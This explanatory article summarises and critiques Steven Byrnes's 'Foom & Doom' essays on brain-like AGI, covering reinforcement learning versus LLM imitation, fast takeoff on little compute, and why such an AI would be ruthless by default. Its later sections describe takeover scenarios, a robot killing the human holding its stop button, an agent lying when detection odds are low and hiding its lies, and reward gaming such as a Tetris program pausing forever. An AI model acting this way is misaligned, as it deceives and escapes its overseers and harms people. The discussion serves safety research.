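# Steven Byrnes's "Foom and Doom" arguments about brain-like AGI

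## What is "brain-like AGI", and how does it differ from a language model?

"Foom & Doom" is a pair of essays that Steven Byrnes published in June 2025 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where AI safety researchers share and criticise research. Byrnes is a former physicist and a research fellow at the Astera Institute, according to the notes to his Foresight Institute talk, *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*. In the first essay, he argues that a kind of AI nobody has yet invented could go from seeming irrelevant to far outthinking humanity within about two years, using very little computing power. In the second, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that such an AI would by default scheme against people and care nothing for them, unless someone first finds a new idea in technical alignment, the work of giving an AI the goals its makers intend.

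Both essays defend parts of an older scenario that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky did much to popularize. In it, a small team builds an AI that repeatedly improves itself, and within days or months ("foom") the world contains a superintelligence that doesn't care whether humans survive ("doom"). Byrnes also expects a small team, a sudden takeoff and an indifferent AI, but he doesn't think the takeoff requires recursive self-improvement. He thinks an AI might well redesign itself, but that takeoff would be sudden even if it didn't. He says most AI safety researchers now find the scenario far-fetched because they expect superintelligence to grow out of large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots. He expects it to come from a different kind of algorithm, so much of his argument depends on what that algorithm is and how much it would differ from an LLM.

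Byrnes defines his terms more strictly than other people do. He uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can work out unfamiliar things and carry through large projects without human help. His test, which he repeats in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), is to write a business plan, found a company and grow it over some years to $1 billion a year in revenue, with no human intervention. He wrote there that the LLMs of the time fell "wildly, comically short". Few individual people could pass the test, but groups of people do, and Byrnes counts a group of cooperating AGIs as an AGI. He doesn't consider exam scores sufficient evidence of AGI, because they mostly measure what a system already knows. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every domain.

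### An agent that rates its own plans

Brain-like AGI is AGI that gets its abilities from the same algorithmic tricks as the human brain. It would share people's method of learning and deciding, which Byrnes places in a family that computer scientists call actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning, but it need not have human drives. Byrnes does not mean whole brain emulation, which would copy a particular person's brain into software, spiking neural networks, which imitate the electrical pulses of neurons, or evolutionary search, which would breed algorithms by mutation and selection.

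Each part of the name has a counterpart in ordinary life. Take someone who leaves work hungry. She has built up a world model, a store of predictions about what follows from what: turning left leads past the noodle shop, the shop closes at nine, noodles are filling. She can use it to compare plans before acting, such as getting noodles or going home to cook. The actor is the part of the system that proposes and carries out plans. The critic, or value function, rates each plan by a learned guess at how much reward it will bring. If it gives noodles a 4 and cooking a 3, she turns left and eats at the noodle shop.

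Now the reward function comes in. In people, Byrnes holds, this is innate circuitry, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which treats eating when hungry as good and pain as bad. If the noodles are superb and the reward is 9, the critic's guess of 4 was too low by 5, and learning moves the guess part of the way towards the result. With a learning rate of 0.2 the new value is 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 5. Tomorrow the mere thought of turning left will appeal a little more. (A real learner also has to pass credit back to earlier steps, such as leaving the office on time, but the principle is the same.)

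The world model learns separately, by comparing its predictions with what happens. If she had found the shop shut, she would have learned something about its opening hours whether or not she cared about noodles. Byrnes's argument relies heavily on this division, in which the world model supplies facts and everything the agent wants ultimately comes from reward.

Byrnes compares brain-like AGI to an existing system, DeepMind's MuZero, which learned Go, chess, shogi and a set of Atari video games without studying human play. It built its own model of each game, searched through possible moves and learned from the score. Byrnes thinks the safety profile of a brain-like AGI would be more like MuZero's than an LLM's, though not exactly like either. He points out that if MuZero's reward were set to zero everywhere, it would make random moves forever, because it has no other source of preferences.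 A brain-like AGI would have a vastly richer world model that includes people, but its competence would also come from searching for actions that lead to reward.

### Prediction that turns into behaviour

An LLM begins as a neural network with random settings. In pretraining, developers run enormous amounts of text through it, and at every point the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Where the text continues with "carrots", training makes "carrots" a little more probable in that context. The model then generates text by drawing tokens from those same probabilities. Training therefore turns the observation that a person wrote "carrots" in a given context directly into a tendency to write "carrots" there. Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior", and he thinks people have stopped noticing how odd it is.

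Brains have no such shortcut. Someone listening to a sentence also predicts the next word, but that is a prediction about incoming sound. Speaking takes motor commands to the throat and mouth, and nothing translates the one into the other automatically. People do imitate each other a great deal, of course. Byrnes's claim is that they do it because they want to, consciously or not, and that the wanting comes from reward. If someone you admire takes up skateboarding you become more likely to try it, and if someone you despise takes it up you become less likely. A pretrained LLM has no such filter. (That difference is also the root of his argument about motives in the second essay.)

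Byrnes has since narrowed his claim about what imitation leaves out. In the comments under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), a later restatement, he grants that LLMs capture deep knowledge and are not parrots, but says they lack the open-ended learning that people keep up over long periods. A commenter objected that this shows only that LLMs are bad at imitating humans, not that imitation itself is limited. Byrnes replied with the example of Joe, who spends a month studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. An LLM can imitate Joe before and after that month, he wrote, but it can't imitate Joe's learning process in a way that would carry over to a new subject. He expects that even watching a thousand people learn category theory, with their diaries included, would teach an LLM the subject but not the general skill of learning. Training an LLM on such records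 could test this prediction.

### Where an LLM's abilities come from

After pretraining, developers apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which steers the model towards answers that people rate highly. They also apply reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check, such as the result of a calculation or code that passes its tests. RLVR looks much more like MuZero. If it supplied most of an LLM's ability, the contrast Byrnes draws would be much weaker.

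When an LLM's output forms part of a skilful plan, Byrnes attributes this 99% to the fact that "humans would output" such a thing in similar circumstances, and 1% to post-training. For brain-like AGI, he thinks the explanation would be 99% that the output belongs to a plan the AI wants to carry out because of past and present reward. He supports the first figure with a made-up example, a prompt that asks for a difficult proof, and guesses the chance of a correct answer after each stage of training. His guesses can be converted into bits by counting each doubling of the chance as one bit.

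| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| Random initialization | 1e-50 | |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| RLHF | 1% | 3.3 |
| RLVR | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining supplies 156 of roughly 164 bits, or 95%, somewhat less than the headline figure. That calculation assumes a ten-token answer. A freshly initialized model spreads its probability more or less evenly over perhaps 100,000 possible tokens, so its chance of producing a particular ten-token string is about 1e-50. Hard proofs are longer than that, and with a fifty-token answer and the same later stages, pretraining's share rises to 99%.

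But this also shows that the percentage means little. Most of those bits are needed to write legible mathematics at all, which any system would have to learn somehow. The remaining eight are the difference between a model that fails 999 times in 1,000 and one that succeeds nearly a third of the time. Byrnes makes the point better when he describes post-training as favouring some pretrained patterns of behaviour over others, rather than building new ones. Researchers have been testing that claim.

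### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

On Byrnes's guesses, a model fresh from pretraining would need about 360 attempts at the proof to match the finished model's 30% chance of success in one. RLVR would then be reducing the number of attempts needed for things the model could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. They compared models before and after RLVR on six mathematics benchmarks, and ran similar comparisons for programming and for problems with images. The models in the mathematics tests were mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, plus one LLaMA model.

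With one attempt per problem, the RLVR models did better than the base models, as expected. As the number of attempts (k) rose into the tens and hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about nine percentage points at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 fell, so the model became more reliable but could solve a narrower range of problems.

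A model can reach the right number by luck, through a wrong argument, so Yue and colleagues checked by hand the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved. They found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that RLVR improves the reasoning itself, not only the rate of correct final answers. The hand-check partly answers this objection, but it covered only a small sample.

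Another result fits Byrnes's argument rather well. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate the written-out reasoning of a stronger one, extended the range of problems the small model could solve. But the stronger model in that experiment, DeepSeek-R1, had itself been through large-scale reinforcement learning, so some of what the small model copied may have come from that training.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a smaller experiment, supports the same conclusion, with a qualification. It isolated 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RL and right after it. Before RL, the model could already solve every one of them at least once in 64 attempts. Much of the gain from a short RL run came from formatting answers as expected. But when the researchers trained for another 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, accuracy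 under lenient marking, which ignores format, rose from 30% to about 41%.

The best counter-example is *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). It cites an earlier project, ProRL, which found that RL could extend a model's abilities on letter puzzles that the base model did poorly on, but ProRL's broad mixture of training data made it hard to tell what had caused the improvement. Sun, Cao and colleagues therefore built puzzles that no model could have seen before. They took the mechanics of *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, and wrote a new programming language for it. In one family of puzzles, the model must write a program that accepts any tape containing a given sequence of colours. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been through ordinary post-training solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts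 each.

Standard RLVR failed too, because the algorithm learns by comparing successful attempts with failed ones, and there were no successes to compare. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. The model improved a little and then stalled. After they switched back to all-or-nothing reward, the success rate stayed under 1% for about 450 training steps and then rose sharply. The finished model solved the whole family.

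This is hard to describe as favouring a pattern the model already had, unless any pattern with a probability above zero counts. But it would barely change Byrnes's percentage. No success in 12,800 attempts suggests a chance of success below roughly one in 4,000, so reaching near-certainty takes at least 12 bits, still a small fraction of what it takes to get from random initialization to writing a correct program. The new skill was also fairly narrow. In the wider study, trained models handled harder versions of familiar problems and new combinations of skills, but did badly when the solution needed a different kind of idea.

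More practical work offers suggestive but weaker evidence. *KARL* (2026), which trains an agent to search for information over many steps, reports that after three rounds of RL the agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with 16. Yue's team had named this kind of multi-step interaction as a missing ingredient. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that applying RL directly to partly pretrained models raised both pass@1 and pass@32. But 16 or 32 attempts are too few to settle the question, because in the 2025 comparison the base models often pulled ahead only with more attempts.

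These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. RL can strengthen a behaviour only after the model happens to produce it. If only a finished, correct answer earns a reward and the model never produces one, RL has nothing to strengthen. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, improving much on the base model with such rewards can take exponentially many tries. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that RL can teach behaviours with negligible probability in the base model if the rewards are correct enough and dense enough, meaning that they give credit for partial progress. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) found that small models that had mastered every component of a task could still fail to learn the combination by RL if they never sampled a complete solution. After the models were trained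 on a modest number of worked examples, RL made large gains. Because RL's gains in that experiment depended on earlier imitation, a single percentage for the contribution of either is rather hard to interpret.

Most of these experiments use small models and short training runs, and the developers of the strongest systems may be well past them. Byrnes's own remarks on scale are impressions. In 2025 he wrote that RLHF uses vastly less computing power than pretraining, and that RLVR uses a more substantial amount, but mostly to generate attempts, with relatively few updates to the network. Even if he is right, relatively few updates can matter a lot, as the robot puzzles show. A reader of his 2026 restatement objected that RL makes up a growing part of LLM training and that papers from before this growth will soon lose their relevance. In the restatement, Byrnes still says that LLM abilities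 come "almost entirely" from imitation, and he cites Yue's paper among others.

The objection has merit, and Byrnes had partly conceded it in advance. In *Foom & Doom 2* he allows that his rule of thumb might stop being true if RLVR scales up far enough. He thinks an LLM that got most of its competence from reward would be more like MuZero, and his worries about brain-like AGI would begin to apply to it.

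## Could superintelligence come suddenly from a small project?

Byrnes thinks a small project could suddenly produce superintelligence. His argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) starts from the idea that the algorithm behind human intelligence is fairly simple, so whoever finds it will be nearly finished building superintelligence before anyone else notices.

### A simple core of intelligence

The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has about 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers of neurons. Byrnes thinks it runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts out random and learns everything from vision to engineering. Even if that is wrong, he says, the brain's whole algorithm must be simple enough to fit in a fairly small genome. Little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, yet humans went from the savannah to farming, computers and rockets with the same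 brain design. Nobody can yet explain what the six layers do, so Byrnes concludes that a very powerful learning algorithm remains to be discovered.

He also thinks most people underrate what such an algorithm would do. If asked how an AI would learn to run a restaurant, he expects, someone who thinks LLMs will become AGI would describe a research project to collect emails and files from successful owners, train a model on them, and perhaps build a simulated restaurant for practice. A person who opens a restaurant instead learns as she goes. One AGI design could learn the same way in restaurants, factories and unfamiliar robot bodies, without any human or AI having to develop a separate system for each.

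The chimpanzee comparison is older than LLMs. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated it in a long written exchange. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects a gradual takeoff, argued that usefulness should increase more smoothly in AI because engineers select for it, whereas evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness. Yudkowsky answered that a few genetic changes to a chimpanzee opened up a huge number of new domains at once, so the space of possible designs must contain such jumps. That seems right, but engineers might still take a different path with more intermediate steps.

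Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who wrote the most detailed reply under Byrnes's essay, doubts that a simple core algorithm would make development much faster. He says the core of a modern LLM would fit in a 30-page guide, yet it still took many years of research to get from there to today's systems. He also thinks the brain looks far more complex than an LLM.

Another commenter questioned whether the right algorithm would do anything interesting by itself. He knew of brilliant people with little schooling but no brilliant feral children, so he thought a correct simulation of the cortex might look like a failure until someone gave it a rich world and people to imitate. In response, Byrnes changed a sentence of the essay to say that a correct theory "could" be turned into a simulation with human abilities, given a suitable environment. He doesn't think the environment would be hard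 to supply. His minimal version is a set of existing simulated worlds where the young AGI can stack blocks, plus free two-way access to the internet, especially YouTube. He also cites Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children with no exposure to a grammatical language created among themselves. Those children had each other and inborn social drives, so the example is better evidence that the algorithm is powerful than that Byrnes's minimal environment would be enough.

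### How little computing power?

Byrnes guesses that one consumer gaming GPU (graphics processor) could run an AGI at human level and human speed, and could even train it from scratch. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the computation developers were using for LLMs in 2022. His comparison is with GPT-4, which took about 2e25 FLOP (basic arithmetic operations), so his estimate is about 2e22 FLOP. He bases it on his view of what the brain computes, which he defends elsewhere.

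His other estimates are consistent with the headline claim, and even slightly more extreme. He expects that researchers would in practice use about ten H100s, the data-centre chips that Nvidia sold for training LLMs, and that training to adult level would take perhaps two weeks. An H100 performs about 1e15 FLOP per second at its peak, and two weeks is 1.2 million seconds, so ten of them could do at most 1.2e22 FLOP. Large training runs typically reach around 40% of peak, so the total would be about 5e21 FLOP. At $3 an hour per chip, the run would cost roughly $10,000.

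A commenter gave a higher estimate of the computation in a human lifetime, about 3e23 FLOP, which cost around $200,000 at the time. So Byrnes could be wrong by a factor of 25, and thousands of organizations could still afford the run.

Greenblatt objects mainly to the order of events. He expects someone to use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. He expects the first working version of a new algorithm to be inefficient, but developers will be able to compensate by using the data centres built for LLMs. They could also combine the early version with LLMs, so that it adds to existing trends rather than causing a sudden jump.

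Byrnes doesn't think the combination would help. He imagines a smart woman, Alice, with a module that makes her repeat whatever Bob says whenever the same context recurs. Normally she would say "huh?" when Bob made no sense to her, but the module would get in the way of her understanding him. Greenblatt replied that he was instead asking whether developers can find some use for human data, and he noted that LLMs transfer what they learn from random code repositories to all kinds of other work. Byrnes's example rules out one crude way of mixing the two methods, but a laboratory would presumably try many others.

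### From unimpressive to superintelligent

Byrnes thinks that once brain-like AI does anything that looks impressive and AGI-like, getting to superintelligence will take another 0 to 30 person-years of research. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which LLMs automate AI research, the same step takes millions of person-years. Byrnes expects it to take at most two years of calendar time, and at the low end, a single training run might go from the first impressive results to superintelligence within a week.

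The answer depends heavily on when people outside the field would start paying attention to brain-like AGI. Byrnes does not claim that the early work will be easy. LLMs readily acquire human knowledge through imitation, while a brain-like AGI would have to build up its abilities gradually. Since LLMs can already do so much, nobody outside the field will care about brain-like AGI until it does something LLMs can't. By then, he argues, it must already use language and do original intellectual work, and any obstacle that could have kept it from becoming ASI would have kept it from doing those things too.

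His analogy is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but very little more, mostly extra training, to get it far beyond any human. Developers could also improve a brain-like AGI well past human level by adding neurons, running it faster, making it more interested in ideas than in gossip, or copying it and merging what the copies learn. Byrnes pictures the result as a million telepathic, sped-up John von Neumanns.

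Greenblatt tried to measure how quickly Go programs passed through the human range. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat better than the best. It gained about 1.9 standard deviations of human skill while its total computation grew less than threefold. Progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, so he settled on an estimate of 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase in computation. He puts a skilled human 2 standard deviations above the median player and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 above, a gap of 5.5.

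| Gain per tenfold compute | Extra compute to cover 5.5 standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 4 | about 24 times |
| 2 | about 560 times |
| 1.2 | about 40,000 times |

Greenblatt himself gives a rounder range of 30 to 300 times for Go. The last row uses the rate of 1.2 that he expects in practice when AIs are matching top humans, which he left to a later post to justify. If a skilled-human AGI took 1.2e22 FLOP to train and that rate held, a strongly superhuman one would take nearly 5e26, over 20 times as much as GPT-4's training run. Better algorithms would reduce the compute needed, and copying and speeding up a human-level system might produce superintelligence without that much training. Still, Byrnes's own analogy allows for progress that is much slower and takes much more compute than he describes.

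Byrnes's general argument against gradual takeoff is a challenge to sceptics to explain what would hold progress back. They can say that any one easy improvement, such as more copies or more speed, will come early and make up for other weaknesses. But they must then name an obstacle that lets the system do impressive things while keeping it short of ASI through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and Byrnes can't think of one. If researchers did get stuck, they could consult some 100,000 neuroscience papers, whose details would start to make sense once someone understood the broad outline.

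Greenblatt suggested that early systems might need 1,000 times more computation than a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, and that closing this gap would take time.

Another commenter made a similar argument from evolution. Evolution works by local search, so if the brain's algorithm consists of, say, 20 innovations, each was probably useful when it appeared, before the next one arrived. AI researchers who have found only some of them might therefore have an AGI that is very expensive or no more capable than an unskilled person. Byrnes replied that AI missing some of the parts would fail his first threshold as well, so the world would still see nothing impressive until the last 30 person-years. A third commenter added that a copied steam engine may not run until the last piece goes in, even though its inventors improved it step by step. The objector then asked why the remaining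 work should be small when the earlier work was large. Byrnes's answer again depends on the simple core, and a reader who doubts the core has least reason to accept this part of his argument.

Byrnes's takeoff doesn't depend on self-improvement, as a 2014 formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom shows. In the formula, the rate at which intelligence grows equals optimization power (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving it). People who expect a fast takeoff from LLMs think recalcitrance is high and rising, but that AIs doing AI research will raise optimization power even faster. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low. If the work takes 30 person-years, fifteen people can do it in two years, whereas a million person-years of work would take them more than 60,000 years. Self-improvement could shorten the two years slightly near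 the end, but an AI good enough at research to make much difference would by then be good at everything else too.

### Does the history of LLMs support a quick finish?

Byrnes returned to the dispute with Greenblatt in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). One view is that people working on a machine-learning method quickly get close to its maximum efficiency. The other is that there is a long tail of improvements, which take thousands of person-years and together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude. Byrnes leans towards the first, since a long tail would be the kind of slow bottleneck he says he can't find.

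Byrnes's main evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). An earlier estimate was that algorithms had made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed key innovations from small models one at a time and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that the innovations they hadn't tested contributed less than another tenfold gain. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by the same group, attributes most of the total to innovations whose benefit grows with scale, mainly the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all LLMs. Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms other than the Transformer have contributed perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018.

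Byrnes checked this against nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2, a 2019 LLM. Nanochat cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. He attributes the 600-fold saving to rough factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. He says the data gains would not apply to a brain-like AGI because it wouldn't depend on a training corpus.

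Commenters disputed the low figure. One listed 15 techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach's experiments left out, and another pointed out that experiments on small models may miss gains that appear only in larger ones. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computation needed to reach an existing level of capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. That estimate counts any way of reaching the same capability with less computation, including better data, so it and Byrnes's figure can both be right.

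If Byrnes's numbers are right, the two gains of 5 and 2.5 multiply to 12.5 in seven years. At that pace, removing a 1,000-fold inefficiency would take nearly two decades. The history therefore supports him only if new methods never start out 1,000 times worse than they could be, and Greenblatt denies this. If the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, the next breakthrough's advantage might also first appear in a large data centre. Byrnes calls the analogy weak evidence either way.

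### LLMs as "mundane" research tools

In 2025 Byrnes also predicted that LLMs would not get to ASI, "not soon, not ever". He expected them to help find the new paradigm only as tools like Google or a code editor, not as autonomous researchers. Events since then suggest that the second prediction was wrong.

To explain how a simple idea could stay hidden despite large rewards, Byrnes used the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that carries a $1 million prize. When considering why nobody had solved it, he wrote, "I guess it's hard," but added that the proof needn't be intricate, since many proofs look elegant in hindsight.

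On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's LLM. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checking programs had accepted it. Written versions ran to over 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Someone may yet find a short proof, and Byrnes's logical point still holds, because a problem can be hard without having a complicated answer. But his example now looks closer to a hard problem with a complicated answer.

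Alpöge guided Claude for months on the Riemann proof, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credits it with a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). That looks like collaboration with a strong colleague, but other results needed less guidance. Torres's digest mentions 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

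AI research is a more direct test, because Byrnes was predicting who would discover the next paradigm. Faster research alone wouldn't prove him wrong, since LLMs could speed it up a great deal while people still chose its direction. But the speed-up already looks like more than a code editor provides. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI described in September 2026 how it uses AI to speed up its own AI research, and that its chief scientist was worried enough about the pace of progress to call for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

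Byrnes had begun to adjust his view before most of this happened. In an interview in early 2026, he said he hadn't yet installed a coding agent but believed the reports, and he supposed that the power of current LLMs would have surprised him. He withdrew the word "plateau" because LLMs keep improving, just as chess engines keep getting better at chess. He now claimed that LLMs will never match the brain in some ways, above all in building new concepts on top of other new concepts for months or years. An LLM keeps what it has just worked out in its context window, the text it can attend to at one time, while its lasting knowledge is stored in its weights. He said that millions of LLMs sealed in a box for thousands of years would not develop science and technology as people did.

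The Riemann proof is some evidence against this version too. Byrnes had said that LLMs would break down if they had to keep building complexity on complexity with the new ideas only in context, and the proof is 17 million lines long. But a growing library of checked results may have served as the lasting memory that the model lacks, and mathematics suits such a library unusually well. A person also chose the direction. Byrnes's own test of AGI is running a company without human help, which the proof does not meet, so the forecast about ASI remains open.

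Byrnes says he isn't sure he cares whether LLMs discover the next paradigm by themselves, because he is writing about the world after that discovery. But discovery by LLMs would affect the takeoff he describes. Automated researchers could shorten the search, and the new algorithm would arrive in a world that already had many capable AIs and the data centres to run them.

### When, and who could build it

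Byrnes guessed in 2025 that ASI would take "probably 5 to 25 years", which means 2030 to 2050. To support the early end, he noted that LLMs went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and that the next paradigm won't have to wait for huge data centres. He doubted it would come sooner because of his sense of where researchers then stood. One commenter saw no reason to expect a breakthrough even within ten years if LLMs fall short, given how long neuroscientists have been working on the problem. Another replied that experiments on the scale of a human lifetime had only just become cheap, but said this alone wouldn't lead him to put the chance of a breakthrough within ten years above about 25%.

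If Byrnes is right about cost, tens of thousands of groups will be able to train ASI from scratch once the method is known. Monitoring every large data centre would then help governments only a little. The research he worries about consists of small, openly published experiments, and he considers regulating it hopeless. He thinks campaigns against LLMs may even backfire, because researchers who want to replace LLMs with something more powerful can present themselves as allies. By contrast, on Greenblatt's account, the first dangerous systems would need large clusters for a year or more, and monitoring would catch them.

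A short takeoff would also leave little time to use the new AIs for safety research. Byrnes expects that by the time they could contribute to it, they would find it easier to invent ASI, which would take only a bit more iteration. A group with a long lead and excellent secrecy might slow down to test things, but he thinks this would gain months at best. He doubts that the new AIs will reach the market before ASI arrives, because any engineer preparing a product could be making the system much better instead.

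He also expects the first ASI to be able to overpower everyone else, including all earlier AIs. A much more capable system could exploit unguarded computers, untapped profits and people open to manipulation. He argues that releasing weaker AGIs first wouldn't use up these opportunities, because each big step in ability exposes new ones. Even with five steps between today and ASI, he thinks at least one would be large enough for the resulting system to overpower what came before.

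One commenter thought physical supply would hold such a system back, since power grids fail within weeks without maintenance. Byrnes replied with a deliberately minimal scenario in which all humans are dead and one AI as clever as von Neumann has a chip, a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. He wrote that the AI could scavenge more chips and panels and would have all the time it needed. The commenter still expected an AI to need months or years before it could do without people, which would give humans some time to respond. Byrnes sees no way to avoid a moment when a single AI could take over. Even an AI that protected the world from its rivals and then deleted itself would have had the power to take over, and people would have had to rely on its motives.

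## Why would such an AI be ruthless by default?

Byrnes expects those motives to make the AI a "ruthless sociopath". In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he uses the term for an AI that would lie, cheat and steal whenever that served its own goals, and wouldn't care whether anyone, including its programmers, lived or died. He doesn't mean the term clinically, and he wouldn't apply it to a person who is kind to friends and cruel to enemies.

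Such an AI doesn't care about people for their own sake. Byrnes illustrates this kind of care with the example of Alice, a retired hospice nurse who is snowed in with her dying daughter, Beth. Nobody else will reach the house before Beth dies, and nobody will ever know how Alice treated her. Alice could torture Beth out of curiosity, wash the dishes, or comfort her. Byrnes predicts that more than 90% of people in Alice's place would comfort Beth, although they would gain nothing by it. A ruthless AI would comfort her only if doing so helped it get something else it wanted.

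Byrnes claims that such an AI would be ruthless by default, meaning without techniques that nobody has invented yet. He thinks a solution probably exists, because human brains can produce both capability and kindness. He doesn't object to ruthlessness in a program that plays chess or designs computer chips.

### The argument step by step

Put together from *Foom & Doom 2* and the 2026 restatement, the argument runs as follows:

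1. An AI that founds companies or invents new sciences must find actions that random choice would almost never hit on, so something has to explain how it finds them.
2. In practice, only two things can explain it. One is imitation of skilled humans. The other is consequentialism, which here means wanting certain outcomes and searching for actions that bring them about.
3. Imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know, so an ASI would have to rely on consequentialism.
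4. A search for ways to reach an outcome will settle on lying to people or harming them whenever that works best, unless the AI also cares about honesty or about people.
5. Learning about people doesn't make an AI care about them. In a brain-like AGI, caring could come only from the reward function.
6. Nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that would produce it.

Therefore an ASI will be ruthless by default.

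When a commenter asked why there should be only two explanations, Byrnes replied that conventional programming can also do impressive things, but he doesn't think it leads to ASI. He said that if another approach looked promising, lots of people would be working on it and he would have heard. That is a reasonable summary of the field, but it doesn't prove that there are only two explanations. It also leaves open what happens when an AI combines imitation and search, as LLMs increasingly do.

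The claim about search is easiest to see in a toy example. Liron Shapira, who interviewed Byrnes for his podcast *Doom Debates* in early 2026, described one by the investor Jaan Tallinn. A simulated robot on a grid has to push boxes to a finish line, and a human on the grid holds a remote control with a stop button. A plain search for the highest-scoring path returns one in which the robot first rolls over the human, because it scores higher when nobody can stop it. This happens because the score doesn't include the human's survival, not because the program dislikes the human.

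Byrnes calls algorithms of this kind "ruthless-ifiers", because they turn harmless-sounding objectives into dangerous ones. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a drive to maximize the probability that the human is happy, and forcibly drugging the human might do that very well. Similarly, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". Suppose the agent gains 10 points from a lie but loses 50 if the programmers notice. If they catch 30% of lies, the average penalty is 15, which is more than the agent gains. But in a situation where they catch only 10%, the average penalty is 5, so the agent scores higher by lying. It can also raise its score by getting better at hiding lies.

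As evidence, Byrnes cites the experience of people who built reinforcement learning agents in the 2010s and a list of examples DeepMind published in 2020. In one, a program playing Tetris paused the game forever to avoid losing. These programs had little or no concept of people, so the examples show how search exploits an objective, but not how an agent that understood people would treat them.

### Learning about people without caring about them

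Byrnes argues that understanding people well would not by itself give an AI any of their values. His example is an ice-cream queue. You see Ahmed in the queue and learn that he wants ice cream, that he gets it after a few minutes, and that nobody minds. You can use these facts to get ice cream if you already like it, but they give you no reason to join him if you don't.

Facts about other people's feelings work the same way. Hunters think about what their prey wants, and soldiers about what their enemies believe, in order to kill them. Most people do more than learn facts about Ahmed. They may feel sorry for him if he looks sad, or want to join a queue because other people are in it. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, which are so familiar that people mistake them for a natural result of intelligence. He thinks this mistake leads them to assume that an agent that cooperates in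 the 95% of situations where cooperation benefits it will also cooperate in the other 5%. He also says some psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths empathy only made them better at faking it.

A commenter suggested that people might absorb kindness from their culture without any reward, as they may absorb other habits of thought. The commenter's example was object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. Byrnes replied that chicks behave as if they understand object permanence even if they have never met another animal. He added that there is no culture where people are kind because being mean has never occurred to them. People know they could be mean, and they choose according to what they want. The commenter conceded the main point but still wondered whether culture helps shape what people want. Byrnes allows something similar in a reply to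 another commenter on the 2026 essay, where he says that raising a nice human might require a human body, a human community and human speed. If so, kindness would be even harder to produce in an AI.

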